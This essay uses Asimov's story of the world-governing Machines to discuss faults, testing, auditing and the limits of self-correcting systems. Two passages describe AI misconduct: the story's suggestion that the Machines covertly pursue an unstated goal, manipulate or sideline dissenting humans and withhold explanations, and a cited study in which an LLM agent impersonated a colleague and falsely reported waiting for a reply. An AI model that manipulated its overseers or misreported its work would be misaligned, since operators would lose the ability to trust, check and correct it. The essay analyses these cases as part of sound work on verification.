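# Whether self-correcting AI systems can be assured error-free, and why their operators may be unable to verify them

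## The question and its first statement

Institutions use automated systems to decide which claims to pay, which applicants to interview and how much stock to order. Sometimes the results differ from what the institution expected and nobody can find out why. The organisation that designed the system may then answer that the system detects and repairs its own errors, and so cannot be to blame. Computer science, statistics, engineering and law all bear on whether anyone can give such an assurance and whether the institution could check it. These questions arise for plain accounting software as well as for artificial intelligence (AI), though the means of checking differ considerably between the two.

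Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) contains an early and fairly complete statement of the dispute. Its last story, "The Evitable Conflict", is set in 2052, when four vast computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, direct the world economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, heads the government that relies on them and has noticed small problems. World Steel has overproduced by twenty thousand long tons. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden have fallen short since the spring, and a hydroponics plant at Tientsin is laying men off. Each problem is minor, and the surplus steel would meet world demand for a few days at most, but the Machines exist to prevent such imbalances.

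In the Eastern Region, waste from misjudged supply and demand has risen from roughly a thousandth of one percent of turnover in the Machine's first years to just under a tenth of one percent. Byerley finds the rise disturbing. The regional official, Ching Hso-lin, does not, because the yeast industry has grown twentyfold in the meantime and he expects imperfections to increase with complexity.

Byerley has already raised the matter with Vincent Silver, Director of Research at U.S. Robots, the company that built the Machines. Silver never appears in the story, so the reader has only Byerley's account of his position. Silver accepts the figures but denies that an error in the Machines produced them, arguing that the Machines are "self-correcting" and that an error in their circuits would violate the laws of nature. Byerley told him to have his staff check anyway. Silver replied that he couldn't,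 and that "no human could".

His reason is how the company arrived at the design. A team of mathematicians spent several years calculating a "positronic brain" (Asimov's invented technology) that could do similar calculations. They used that brain to calculate a more complicated one, used the new one to calculate another more complicated still, and so on through ten steps. By the tenth step, they could no longer follow the design in detail.

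So Byerley and Silver secretly gave a Machine the original data for the steel decision, its own answer, and a record of what had happened since, and asked it to explain the discrepancy. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver saw two possible reasons. The Machine may have had too little data, which he conceded was unlikely, or the First Law of Robotics, the built-in rule that no robot may harm a human being, may have prevented it from giving any answer to data implying that it could do harm.

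### The explanations the characters try

The obvious explanation is a fault in the Machines, but Byerley drops it on Silver's word. All four Machines are giving imperfect results. Susan Calvin, the company's elderly specialist in robot behaviour, points out that each one's data includes the assumption that the other three are sound. If one went wrong, the rest would too, so four sets of bad answers could come from a single defect.

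Byerley next reasons that if the Machines cannot err, people must be feeding them false data, and he tours the regions to investigate. Hiram Mackenzie, who governs the Northern Region and knows some robotics, tells him this cannot be the cause either, because both people and mechanical devices screen the data before it goes in. Mackenzie adds that a wrong datum is one that conflicts with everything else known. If someone tells the Machine that the average July temperature in Iowa is 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it will not give an answer. A falsehood could get through only as part of a consistent body of falsehoods that was either too subtle for the Machine to detect or wholly outside its experience.

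Mackenzie allows that there are data nobody can supply. Experienced cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, listening to it and touching it with their tongues, but they cannot say what they are measuring, so nobody can enter it into the Machine. This is a different problem from false data, and Mackenzie half suggests that better questions from capable people might make the imbalances disappear.

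Back in New York, Byerley concludes that the data and the answers are right, but someone is ignoring the answers. He suspects members of the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who resent taking instructions from a computer. Its members include five directors of World Steel, at least one man involved in the company that ran the Almaden mines, and Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the Mexican Canal when part of it caved in. Officials had run Villafranca's data and assumptions through the Machine again and got different answers from the ones he had used. He protested that the Machine had given him another answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully, and then he resigned. Byerley counts him among the saboteurs and proposes to outlaw the Society and bar its members from responsible posts.

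Calvin rejects this and offers a fourth explanation, that the Machines are deliberately pursuing a goal nobody had stated. She argues that disobedience cannot account for the losses, because every act of disobedience becomes data for the next problem. A Machine can learn how far a given executive will stray from its instructions, then adjust them so that his straying produces the result it wanted. She thinks the Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, have concluded that humanity would suffer if it lost them, and are easing their opponents out of positions of influence. The members of the Society have all done badly, and Calvin thinks the Machines intended this, though Byerley had taken it for the natural result of ignoring good advice. She thinks the Machine's reply was deliberate too, since it said only that it would not admit an explanation,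 not that there was none or that it could find none.

Byerley objects that Calvin does not know any of this. She agrees that it is a guess, though one "based on a lifetime's experience with robots", and tells him he had better rely on it. The story ends without anyone checking her guess.

A story can pose this question, but it can't provide evidence for an answer. Asimov invented both the deviations and their cause, and readers disagree about what he invented. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the robot stories as thought experiments in the control of machines, which is the most one can ask of them. In his summary of this story, the Machines make intentional errors so that people will think them fallible and believe that humans still have a part to play, but Calvin never attributes that purpose to them. The plot remains in use, and Deseret News (2026) opened an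 article about present-day AI with it.

### Two questions in one dispute

Silver makes two claims, which the characters treat as one. The first is that the Machines correct themselves, by which he means that they are error-free, containing no fault that could cause a failure. This is a much stronger claim than that nobody has yet seen one fail. The differences between a fault, a failure and a mere deviation need more exact treatment than the story gives them. Silver's second claim, that no human could check the Machines, is about what people could establish by examining them.

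Whether anyone can guarantee that a system is free from error is a separate question from whether the institution in charge could confirm it, and a bad answer to one does not settle the other. A system might be free of faults although nobody can show it. A developer might hold a good guarantee that its customer lacks the training to follow or the permission to see. An institution with no guarantee may still be able to check a particular answer, as Byerley could by counting the unsold steel.

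Silver's two claims are also in tension. If no human being can examine the Machines, his confidence in them must rest on an argument about how the company made them. Such an argument might be sound. People often trust the result of a calculation too long to repeat because they trust how somebody carried it out. But the argument would have to hold for all ten steps, since each brain depended on calculations by the one before, and Byerley has seen only the argument's conclusion. "I must believe him," he says of Silver, and every explanation he goes on to consider takes that conclusion as a premise, as does Calvin's.

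### Written software and trained models

How thoroughly anyone can check a system depends on what they can inspect. Programmers write ordinary software as source code, a list of instructions that people can read. Suppose a bank's program contains the rule "refuse the loan if repayments would exceed 40 percent of income". An examiner can find that line, ask who chose the figure and why, and have a programmer change it. Real programs may have millions of lines, and faults in how those lines interact can be hard to find, but examiners can still read the instructions.

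Most current AI works differently. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers build it by deep learning, in which a model learns a task from examples instead of following instructions that someone wrote by hand. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. In the usual design, a unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, computes

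*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

and passes the result through a fixed function to the next layer. The numbers *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights, which set how strongly each input counts, and *b* is an adjustable constant. During training an algorithm compares the model's outputs with the training objective and alters the weights so as to reduce the mistakes, over and over, across what may be billions or trillions of examples. (This is correction by the developer's procedure. It is not the same thing as a system that repairs itself in use.)

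A bank could train a model of this kind on its past loans, and the model might learn to refuse most applicants whose repayments would exceed 40 percent of income. That tendency would be spread across a great many weights, not written into the code by a programmer. An examiner could print out every weight and still be unable to predict the model's decision on the next applicant without running it.

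Ordinary code trains and runs every AI model, and developers add other components, such as filters that block harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface and web access. An institution buys or rents a system, and a fault in that system may lie in the model, in the code around it, or in how they fit together.

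A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as answering questions, summarising, translating and writing computer code. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. Developers commonly make one by giving a language model memory, a web browser and control of a computer. Unlike a language model that only produces text, an agent may act on a mistake, for example by placing an order or deleting a file, before anyone notices it.

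The Machines are not an accurate depiction of modern AI. Silver's ten steps distantly resemble distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". But distillation usually goes from a large model to a smaller one, while each of Silver's steps led to a more powerful machine. The closer similarity is that developers of trained models, like the mathematicians at U.S. Robots, devise and carry out a procedure that yields a working design without anyone having to understand that design in detail.

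### Who builds, who runs and who examines

The developer is the organisation that designs or trains the system. The operator is the institution that runs it and answers for its decisions. One organisation may be both, but often a company or public body operates a system it did not help make, and what it knows about the system's inner workings comes mostly from the developer. An auditor neither built the system nor runs it. In the story, U.S. Robots is the developer and Byerley's government is the operator.

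Different professions use the words for checking in different ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly, for a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which states what the program has to do. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones, so a tester needs some independent way of knowing the right answer. An audit is an examination by an outside party that ends in a stated opinion. It may draw on proofs, tests, records and interviews with staff.

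The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "audit" more loosely, to include reviews that an organisation carries out on itself. Brundage and colleagues want third parties to audit the most capable AI systems, because they think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They also warn of an "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and the more limited job that auditors do. An operator in Byerley's position needs an outside audit, since an internal review by U.S. Robots would only give him Silver's assurance again.

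By these definitions, very little checking happens in "The Evitable Conflict". Silver rules out any human verification of the circuits. The nearest thing to a test is the rerun of Villafranca's figures, in which officials used the Machine's second answer to decide what its first had been. There is no audit either. Byerley tells Calvin he is consulting her because nobody else understands robots well enough to help him, but she has spent her whole career at U.S. Robots, and Silver recommended her.

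## What counts as an error, and what a deviation shows

In Asimov's story, Silver uses "error" to mean both a defect in a Machine's circuits and a bad result in its answers. The dispute is about whether a defect caused the bad results. Engineers use separate words for the defect and the bad result, and a third for what happens between them.

### Faults, errors and failures

Researchers still use the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure occurs when a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and does so if it reaches the output. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

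Suppose a bank's loan program ignores the second income when a couple applies together. That defect is a fault, and it lies dormant as long as only single people apply. When a couple applies, the program stores a household income that is too low, which is an error. If the program then refuses them a loan they should have had, that is a failure. If the first income alone is enough to qualify, the program approves the loan despite the error, so there is no failure, but the fault is still there for the next couple.

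According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the development faults left in large, complex software are "elusive". They become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, so they are hard to reproduce. A rerun that gives a good answer is therefore weak evidence that the first answer was good. An elusive fault in the Machine could explain why officials got a different answer when they reran the canal engineer Villafranca's figures.

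Not everyone uses the words this way. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that their meanings vary between standards. It adopts an international vocabulary in which an error can also be a human action, such as a programmer's slip, and a fault is the resulting defect in the software. An operator whose supplier promises "no errors" therefore needs to ask what the supplier means by "error".

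The same chain applies to AI agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate it with an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was the decision to rename the account. The error was the agent's running record that Turner had received the question, and the failure was that the run ended with the job undone. In 95 failed runs of other agents, the fault entered at a median of 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. An investigator who looks only at the point where things visibly went wrong will usually be looking too late. (A language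 model did the tracing, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.)

### Failure depends on what the system was for

Nobody can call an output a failure without some idea of what the system should have done. The specification is meant to supply that idea, but the people who write it can get it wrong. Avižienis and colleagues therefore define failure by the system's intended function, not by its specification. A system may do exactly what the specification requires and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault is in the specification. Often people recognise this only from the consequences, so failures can be "subjective and disputable".

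Whether a program's behavior is an error depends on what the program is required to do. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) found that the 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver, a free American tax program, did not properly apply a rule barring married people who file separately from a tax credit for workers on low and moderate incomes. For 2021 the law let them claim the credit, so the program's behavior became correct without any explicit modification.

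The officials in Asimov's story have no agreed requirement for the Machines. Byerley says that under the Machines there will be no unemployment, over-production or shortages. Ching, in the East, is content with waste below a tenth of one percent. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, admits that the Machine's estimate of the labour available for the canal was "a little off", and says his people don't expect too much of it. World Steel's surplus is a failure by Byerley's standard but probably not by Ngoma's, and examining the circuits could not settle which standard is right.

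### Four claims a developer might make

A developer who calls a system reliable may mean any of four things, which run from the strongest to the weakest:

1. The system is error-free, containing no fault that could cause a failure.
2. The system meets its written specification.
3. The system fails in fewer than a fraction *p* of uses, with a stated level of confidence, such as 95 percent.
4. Nobody has seen the system fail.

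A system can meet its specification without being error-free, because the specification may be wrong. A claim about the failure rate covers only how often faults cause failures, so the system may still contain faults. A lack of observed failures may mean very little, because nobody will have seen a failure in a system that nobody has used, or whose users could not recognise one.

Even so, the strongest claim isn't always absurd. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two components. One is conventionally engineered and presumed to contain faults, while the other is simple enough, and has been analysed extensively enough, for a claim of "perfection" to be plausible. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never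 failing in a specific operating environment. This is slightly weaker than having no faults, since a perfect system may still contain faults that the environment never activates. They add that nobody can be certain of perfection, so they look for its probability.

That probability connects claims about correctness with claims about failure rates, a connection Rushby (2009) reviews in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. A perfect system never fails, so the whole risk comes from the possibility that the system is imperfect:

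P(failure on one use) = P(imperfect) × P(failure on one use, if imperfect)

If an assessor puts the chance that a system is imperfect at 1 in 100, and thinks an imperfect version would fail once in 1,000 uses, the risk of failure on any one use is 1 in 100,000. The assessor can reach this figure without showing that the system is error-free. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* points out that developers of safety-critical software work towards correctness while the requirements are stated as probabilities, and that assessors rarely connect the two explicitly.

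Silver's claim is the strongest of the four, and it concerns the most complicated machines in existence. Nothing he tells Byerley about how the company made them would help an assessor estimate the probability that he is wrong.

### Explanations of a deviation

A deviation is a difference, whose cause is not yet known, between the results of a system's outputs and what people expected. Suppose the bank expected 3 percent of its borrowers to default, and 4 percent did. There are at least six possible explanations.

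| Explanation | What happened at the bank | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | Defaults happened to run high | The excess is within the normal spread and shrinks as more loans come due |
| Wrong expectation | The bank took its 3 percent from boom years | Defaults rose equally on similar loans that staff approved without the system |
| Bad input | Applicants overstated their incomes | Payslips contradict the stored figures, and correcting them changes the answers |
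| Outputs not followed | Loan officers approved people the system had refused | The excess defaults are among those overrides |
| Fault | The program ignores some existing debts | With correct inputs the output is still wrong, and a repair removes the excess |
| Different objective | The developer trained the model to maximise interest income | The extra defaults come with extra interest, and training records show that objective |

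Chance is the easiest to estimate. If the bank made 1,000 loans and each had an independent 3 percent risk of default, it should expect 30 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. Forty or more would occur by luck about 4 percent of the time. With 10,000 loans, 400 defaults instead of 300 would be almost six standard deviations too many, so chance would no longer be a serious explanation. But these calculations assume that defaults are independent, which is false in a recession, when many borrowers lose their jobs together.

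Other explanations of a deviation overlap. Ngoma recalls a labour shortage in Mexico that arose because there were too few women in the neighbourhood and nobody had thought to give the Machine that data. An engineer at U.S. Robots might call this bad input. Ngoma's staff might call it a design fault, since someone should have worked out which data the Machine needed. They would agree about what happened but not about who was responsible.

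Nearly all of the evidence in the table depends on records of what went into the system, what came out and what people did next, and those records may not exist. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that weak error handling and limited logging hide the causes of many faults in AI agents, making simple programming mistakes hard to diagnose. Byerley met the same difficulty at Almaden. The European official he interviewed wondered whether the mine's directors had consulted the Machine at all, and had only their word for it.

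### Does the rise in waste indicate a fault?

The East's waste rose nearly a hundredfold, from about 0.001 percent of turnover to just under 0.1 percent. Ching attributes the rise to the yeast industry's twentyfold growth and the complexity that came with it. Growth alone doesn't explain it, because the figure is already a proportion of turnover, but complexity might. If waste came from clashes between pairs of activities, twenty times as many activities would produce about 400 times as many pairs, and so about 20 times as much waste per unit of output. That would raise the figure to 0.02 percent and leave a further factor of almost five to explain. Clashes among three or more activities could account for the rest, but Ching doesn't offer any such calculation or give any sign of having predicted the rise.

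Evidence from elsewhere in the story counts somewhat against him. Output at Almaden has fallen even though Europe has not seriously expanded its industry. The canal was on schedule until six months before Byerley's visit, and the trouble at Tientsin is also only a few months old. Growing complexity would more naturally cause a gradual decline, worst where growth was fastest, than trouble in several regions at once. But Byerley was looking for recent trouble, and because each Machine relies on the other three, a problem caused by complexity in the East might have spread. The waste figures justify looking for a fault but don't show that there is one.

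Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should change an opinion. If F is "the system has a fault of the relevant kind" and D is the deviation, then

P(F | D) = P(D | F) P(F) / [P(D | F) P(F) + P(D | not F) P(not F)]

where P(F | D) means the probability of F given D. Suppose that before the deviation an operator puts the chance of such a fault at 1 percent, and that the deviation is 20 times likelier with a fault than without one, say 40 percent against 2 percent. Out of 10,000 such systems, 100 would have the fault and 40 of those would deviate. Of the 9,900 without it, 198 would deviate. The chance that a deviating system has the fault is therefore 40 in 238, or about 17 percent. A fault is still unlikely, but it is far more likely than it was, and an operator responsible for important decisions would want an investigation.

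A second, independent deviation of the same strength would raise the figure to about 80 percent. But one defect could cause the troubles of all four Machines, so they are not independent, and Byerley can't count them as four separate pieces of evidence. The result also depends on the ratio of 20. If complexity alone made the rise in waste 80 percent likely, and a fault made it 90 percent likely, the same calculation would raise the operator's estimate only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent.

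Suppose the operator sets P(F) to zero at the start, as Byerley does when he accepts that the Machines cannot be in error. The numerator is then zero, so the answer is zero however many deviations occur. Further deviations only make the remaining explanations look more probable, which is how Byerley comes to propose outlawing a political society.

### The designer's argument, premise by premise

The designer argues that the system corrects its errors, so no error persists and the deviation must have another cause. The designer doesn't give enough support for any of these steps.

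A system that corrects its errors may not correct all of them. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors made by AI agents working in web browsers and office software. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52 percent, without outside help, so saying only that they correct their errors would leave out nearly half the cases. Newer models have since overtaken the ones these agents ran on, and a better model might recover more often. A designer still has to state the proportion of errors a system corrects, which engineers call coverage, and which kinds of error that figure includes.

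Even a system that corrects every error it detects may leave undetected errors in place, and repairing an error need not remove the fault that caused it. If the loan program recalculated a couple's income from their payslips, it would correct that application but leave the defect in place for the next one. Detecting an error doesn't guarantee its repair. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 31 percent of cases, but none of the responses removed the wrong state. In 72 percent, evidence against the error was already present before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. The sample contained only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often correction succeeds.

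The last step fails even if no error remains. A system may correct an error only after it has placed the order or refused the loan, when the failure has already happened. And a system that checks its work against a faulty specification will find nothing to correct. Silver is talking about the circuits, but U.S. Robots could have given the Machines the wrong objective even if the circuits were sound.

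An argument close to Silver's is sensible. If a system has a long record of catching its own errors, an investigator with limited time should probably check the data and the staff first. In Bayesian terms, the record lowers the prior probability of a fault, but not to zero. To reach Silver's conclusion, the designer would have to claim that the system corrects every error, including errors in the correcting mechanism and in the specification, before any of them affects an output. The conclusion follows from that claim, but the claim already assumes that the system cannot be at fault, and the deviation is itself some evidence against it.

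### The reply that nothing is wrong

Calvin's answer to Byerley is "Nothing is wrong!" She thinks the Machines know what is good for humanity better than he does, and that the losses serve that end. Replies like this are sometimes correct. A navigation program may send a driver down a longer road because it has data about an accident ahead. The driver can check whether the detour helped by comparing arrival times with someone who took the usual route. The reply is acceptable in that case because the driver and the program have the same goal, an early arrival, and the driver can measure it without asking the program.

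Calvin offers no such measure. She says the ultimate good of humanity might be a farming society, complete urbanisation, a caste system or complete anarchy, and that only the Machines know which. Almost any state of the economy would be consistent with this. An explanation that makes every outcome equally likely gains no support under Bayes' rule from the outcome that occurs. She also thinks the Machine refused to explain itself because the explanation would do harm, so its silence can't count against her view either.

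Byerley could check some consequences of her theory. She predicts that he will meet trouble at every turn if he tries to ban the Society for Humanity. This is a weak test, because powerful men would resist a ban with or without the Machines' help. A better test would compare how often the Society's members and other executives in similar posts lost their positions. If the others lost theirs just as often, that would count against her theory. The layoffs at Tientsin already fit it poorly, since nobody connects them with the Society.

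Byerley could also test Calvin's claim that the Machines allow for disobedience. He could submit the same steel problem twice, changing only the executive who would act on the answer, and compare the answers. He would not have to know how much steel the world needs. Matching answers would count against her claim, although a Machine as capable as she describes might recognise the test.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

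Ordinary testing does require that kind of knowledge. It depends on a test oracle, an independent way to tell whether an output is correct. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) calls a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it or if finding the correct output is too difficult in practice. Such programs are common because people often write a program to get an answer they don't have. Byerley has no independent way to calculate how much steel the Machine should have ordered.

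Metamorphic testing is a partial remedy, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998. The tester looks for a relation that must hold between outputs when the inputs are related in a known way. For a program *f* and two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, it has the form

if R(*x*₁, *x*₂), then S(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

where R relates the inputs and S the outputs. If R holds and S doesn't, at least one of the outputs is wrong, provided that the tester chose a valid relation.

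Tax software is a good example, because working out one person's correct tax may take an expert. A tester can still check that when two people differ only in income, the one with the higher income doesn't owe less. If the program calculates a lower tax for an invented taxpayer with an income of $21,000 than for an otherwise identical one with $20,000, the program is wrong. A computer can repeat this check for thousands of pairs. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used relations of this general kind to find the missing eligibility rules in OpenTaxSolver.

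A program can pass a test and still be wrong. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes American tax brackets in which a single person pays 10 percent on the first $11,600 of income and 12 percent on the next part. On $20,000 the correct tax is $1,160 + $1,008 = $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12 percent on everything gives $2,400, but it passes every test that checks only whether tax rises with income. The paper's remedy is to compare several taxpayers and check how fast the tax rises, which exposes the fault because the program's rate doesn't jump at $11,600 as it should. But each such improvement puts more of the tax law into the test, and the tester may misread the law too.

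With language models, the relations themselves become uncertain. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether one statement followed from another. It answered that there was no clear logical relation, but when they paraphrased the input, it answered that the statement did follow. If the paraphrase kept the meaning, at least one answer was wrong. Across about 560,000 tests of three models, the outputs broke the expected relation 18 percent of the time on average. They examined 937 of these violations by hand and judged only about 60 percent to be real faults in the models. In many of the others, the paraphrase or substitution had changed the meaning, or both answers were acceptable.

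Finding a real violation also doesn't reveal its cause. A failed test of ordinary software usually leads a programmer to a particular piece of code, as Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable*. In a system built on a language model, the cause may lie in billions of parameters, trained on data that the institution using the system has never seen.

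## What self-correction can guarantee

A self-correcting system detects and repairs its own wrong states or outputs without outside intervention. The idea is respectable, although Silver's use of it doesn't work. Engineers have worked on such systems since at least the 1950s, and for some of them mathematicians have proved how often the system will still give a wrong answer. Each proof assumes something about the faults, and its guarantee holds only if the system's faults fit that assumption.

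### Majority voting

The simplest method is to do a job three times and take the answer that at least two of the three results agree on. Suppose a machine has three components, each of which fails on 1 percent of occasions, so that *p* = 0.01. Suppose too that the failures are independent, which means that the failure of one component makes the failure of another no more likely. The group fails if exactly two components fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

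P(group fails) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* = 0.01 this comes to about 0.0003, so the group fails roughly a thirtieth as often as a single component. The calculation slightly overstates the failure rate, because it counts every double failure as a failure of the group. If two components fail in different ways, there is no majority, and the machine can at least raise an alarm.

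When each of three components fails more than half the time, majority voting makes the group less reliable than a single component. If each fails 60 percent of the time, the group fails about 65 percent of the time. The formula also holds only if the vote counter never fails. If the counter gives a wrong result once in a thousand uses, the machine will be wrong at least that often, even if all three components are perfect.

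### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann took up the problem of the unreliable vote counter in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an avoidable accident. He asked whether a machine could be reliable if every part sometimes failed, including the parts that do the correcting.

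It can, provided that the parts are good enough. Von Neumann's correcting part was a "majority organ", which has three inputs and passes on whatever signal at least two of them carry. Suppose the organ reverses its output by mistake with probability ε, and each input is independently wrong with probability η. The output is then wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If an organ errs 0.5 percent of the time and its inputs are wrong 2 percent of the time, the signal is wrong 0.62 percent of the time after one layer of voting and 0.51 percent after two, where it stays however many layers follow. Voting can't remove the organ's own errors, but it stops errors from piling up as the signal travels through the machine. If the organ errs 20 percent of the time, the same formula shows the signal's error rate approaching one half as layers are added. For this kind of voting, the threshold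 between the two outcomes is an organ error rate (ε) of one sixth.

A useful machine has to calculate as well as vote, and calculating introduces more errors, so von Neumann's construction needed more reliable parts than voting alone requires. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) reports his result that three-input majority gates are enough for reliable computation if they fail independently with a probability of at most 0.0073. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) recounts how later researchers sharpened the limits for several kinds of gate. A theorem of Evans and Schulman, which Sun (2025) works through in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, implies that if three-input gates err more than about 21 percent of the time, no arrangement of them can reliably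 compute a function that depends on many inputs.

Sun shows that a circuit of noisy gates must be deeper, and therefore slower, than one of perfect gates to achieve this kind of reliability. In *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, Gacs (1989) adds that a computer made entirely of unreliable components must do many things in parallel, because stored information decays unless something keeps restoring it. A machine that works one step at a time therefore needs some part that never fails.

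Von Neumann's result doesn't support Silver's appeal to the laws of nature. It shows that a designer can make the probability of error small but not zero, and it applies only to parts that fail independently.

### A program that corrects itself

Voting among identical copies protects against parts that wear out or pick up stray interference, but not against a fault in a program, because every copy contains the same fault and gives the same wrong answer. In *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld (1990) found a way around this problem for certain mathematical functions.

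In its simplest form the method needs a linear function, one for which

*f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*)

Suppose *f*(*x*) is the last two digits of 7*x*, for whole numbers *x* from 0 to 99, and that all adding and subtracting also keeps only the last two digits. Then *f*(12) = 84. Suppose a program P gives the right answer for every number except 12, for which it gives 94. Running it on 12 again gives 94 again. The corrector does this instead:

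1. Pick a number *r* at random from 0 to 99.
2. Run the program on *r* and on *x* + *r*.
3. Calculate P(*x* + *r*) − P(*r*).
4. Repeat with a new *r* each time, and return the commonest answer.

If *r* is 50, the corrector calculates P(62) − P(50) = 34 − 50 = −16, and adding 100 gives 84, which is the right answer even though the program cannot solve the original problem.

In general, let ε be the proportion of inputs on which the program is wrong. Since *r* is equally likely to be any number, P(*r*) is wrong with probability ε. Adding a fixed *x* to *r* gives a number that is just as random, so P(*x* + *r*) is also wrong with probability ε. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is therefore at most 2ε, whether or not the two errors are related. In the example, the program fails on one input in a hundred, and exactly two values of *r* produce a wrong answer: 12, because the program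 then runs on 12, and 0, because *x* + *r* is then 12.

Repeating the correction and taking the majority answer makes errors rarer. If each round is wrong at most 2 percent of the time, the majority of five rounds is wrong less than once in 12,000 times, and the majority of eleven less than once in 30 million. A worse program needs more rounds. The MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* start from a program that is wrong on an eighth of its inputs, so each round may be wrong a quarter of the time, and eleven rounds would still leave an error of up to about 3 percent. Once the program is wrong on a quarter of its inputs or more, a single round may be wrong half the time and the argument guarantees nothing.

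The rounds are independent because the corrector draws a new random number for each. The guarantee holds for a faulty program however the programmer's mistakes are distributed, as long as there are not too many of them, and it is stronger than anything Silver offers.

Someone must still establish that the program makes few mistakes. One test is to pick random pairs of inputs and check whether P(*x*) + P(*y*) = P(*x* + *y*). According to the MIT notes, if the check fails for a fraction δ of pairs, and δ is below one sixteenth, the program agrees with some linear function on all but at most a fraction 2δ of its inputs. A program that fails more often may be far from every linear function. The notes give Coppersmith's example of a function that returns 1 if *x* is one more than a multiple of three, −1 if it is one less, and 0 if it is a multiple of three. On a suitable range of numbers, it passes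 the check for seven pairs in nine, but the nearest linear function disagrees with it on two thirds of all inputs.

Even a perfect score shows only that the program computes some linear function. A program that calculated 8*x* where the specification said 7*x* would pass every time, and the corrector would consistently return the wrong answer. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes the remedy, a "neighbor test" that compares the outputs for *z* and *z* + 1. In this example, the outputs must differ by 7, a value the tester takes from the specification because it cannot be determined from the program's own answers.

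Warmbrand lists several functions for which the method works, including multiplication of whole numbers, matrices and polynomials. The method doesn't extend to most institutional decisions. For example, the right decision about one loan applicant can't be found by adding the right decisions about two others chosen at random.

### What the system corrects towards

Every method of self-correction compares something with something else, and calls the difference an error. A thermostat compares the temperature it measures with the temperature on the dial. Suppose its sensor reads two degrees too high. With the dial at 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the heating off when the room reaches 18. If someone opens a window, it brings the room back to 18. More generally, if the sensor adds a bias *b* to the true temperature *T*, and the thermostat holds the reading at *s*, then

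*T* + *b* = *s*, so *T* = *s* − *b*

If a thermostat's sensor is biased, better control only holds the room more steadily at the wrong temperature. The thermostat will record an error close to zero, and so will a second thermostat with the same bias. A separate thermometer without that bias would show the error at once.

Records can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a clerk types an applicant's income as £52,000 instead of £25,000, and the bank's software copies the figure into three databases. If the applicant's employer later sends the right figure to one of them, a program that settles disagreements by majority will change it back to the wrong one. One mistake, copied often enough, will produce by accident the consistent body of falsehoods that Mackenzie thought it would take to mislead a Machine.

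A commercial example is the Pentium, a processor Intel released in 1993. To divide, it repeatedly guessed the next two binary digits of the answer, multiplied the guess by the divisor, and subtracted the result from what was left. Each guess came from a lookup table and could take any of five values, though four would have been enough. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (1994) explained that the extra value made the method "somewhat self-correcting", since a later guess could make up for a poor earlier one. But Intel had left five entries out of the table. When a division needed one of them, the processor made an error too large for later guesses to correct.

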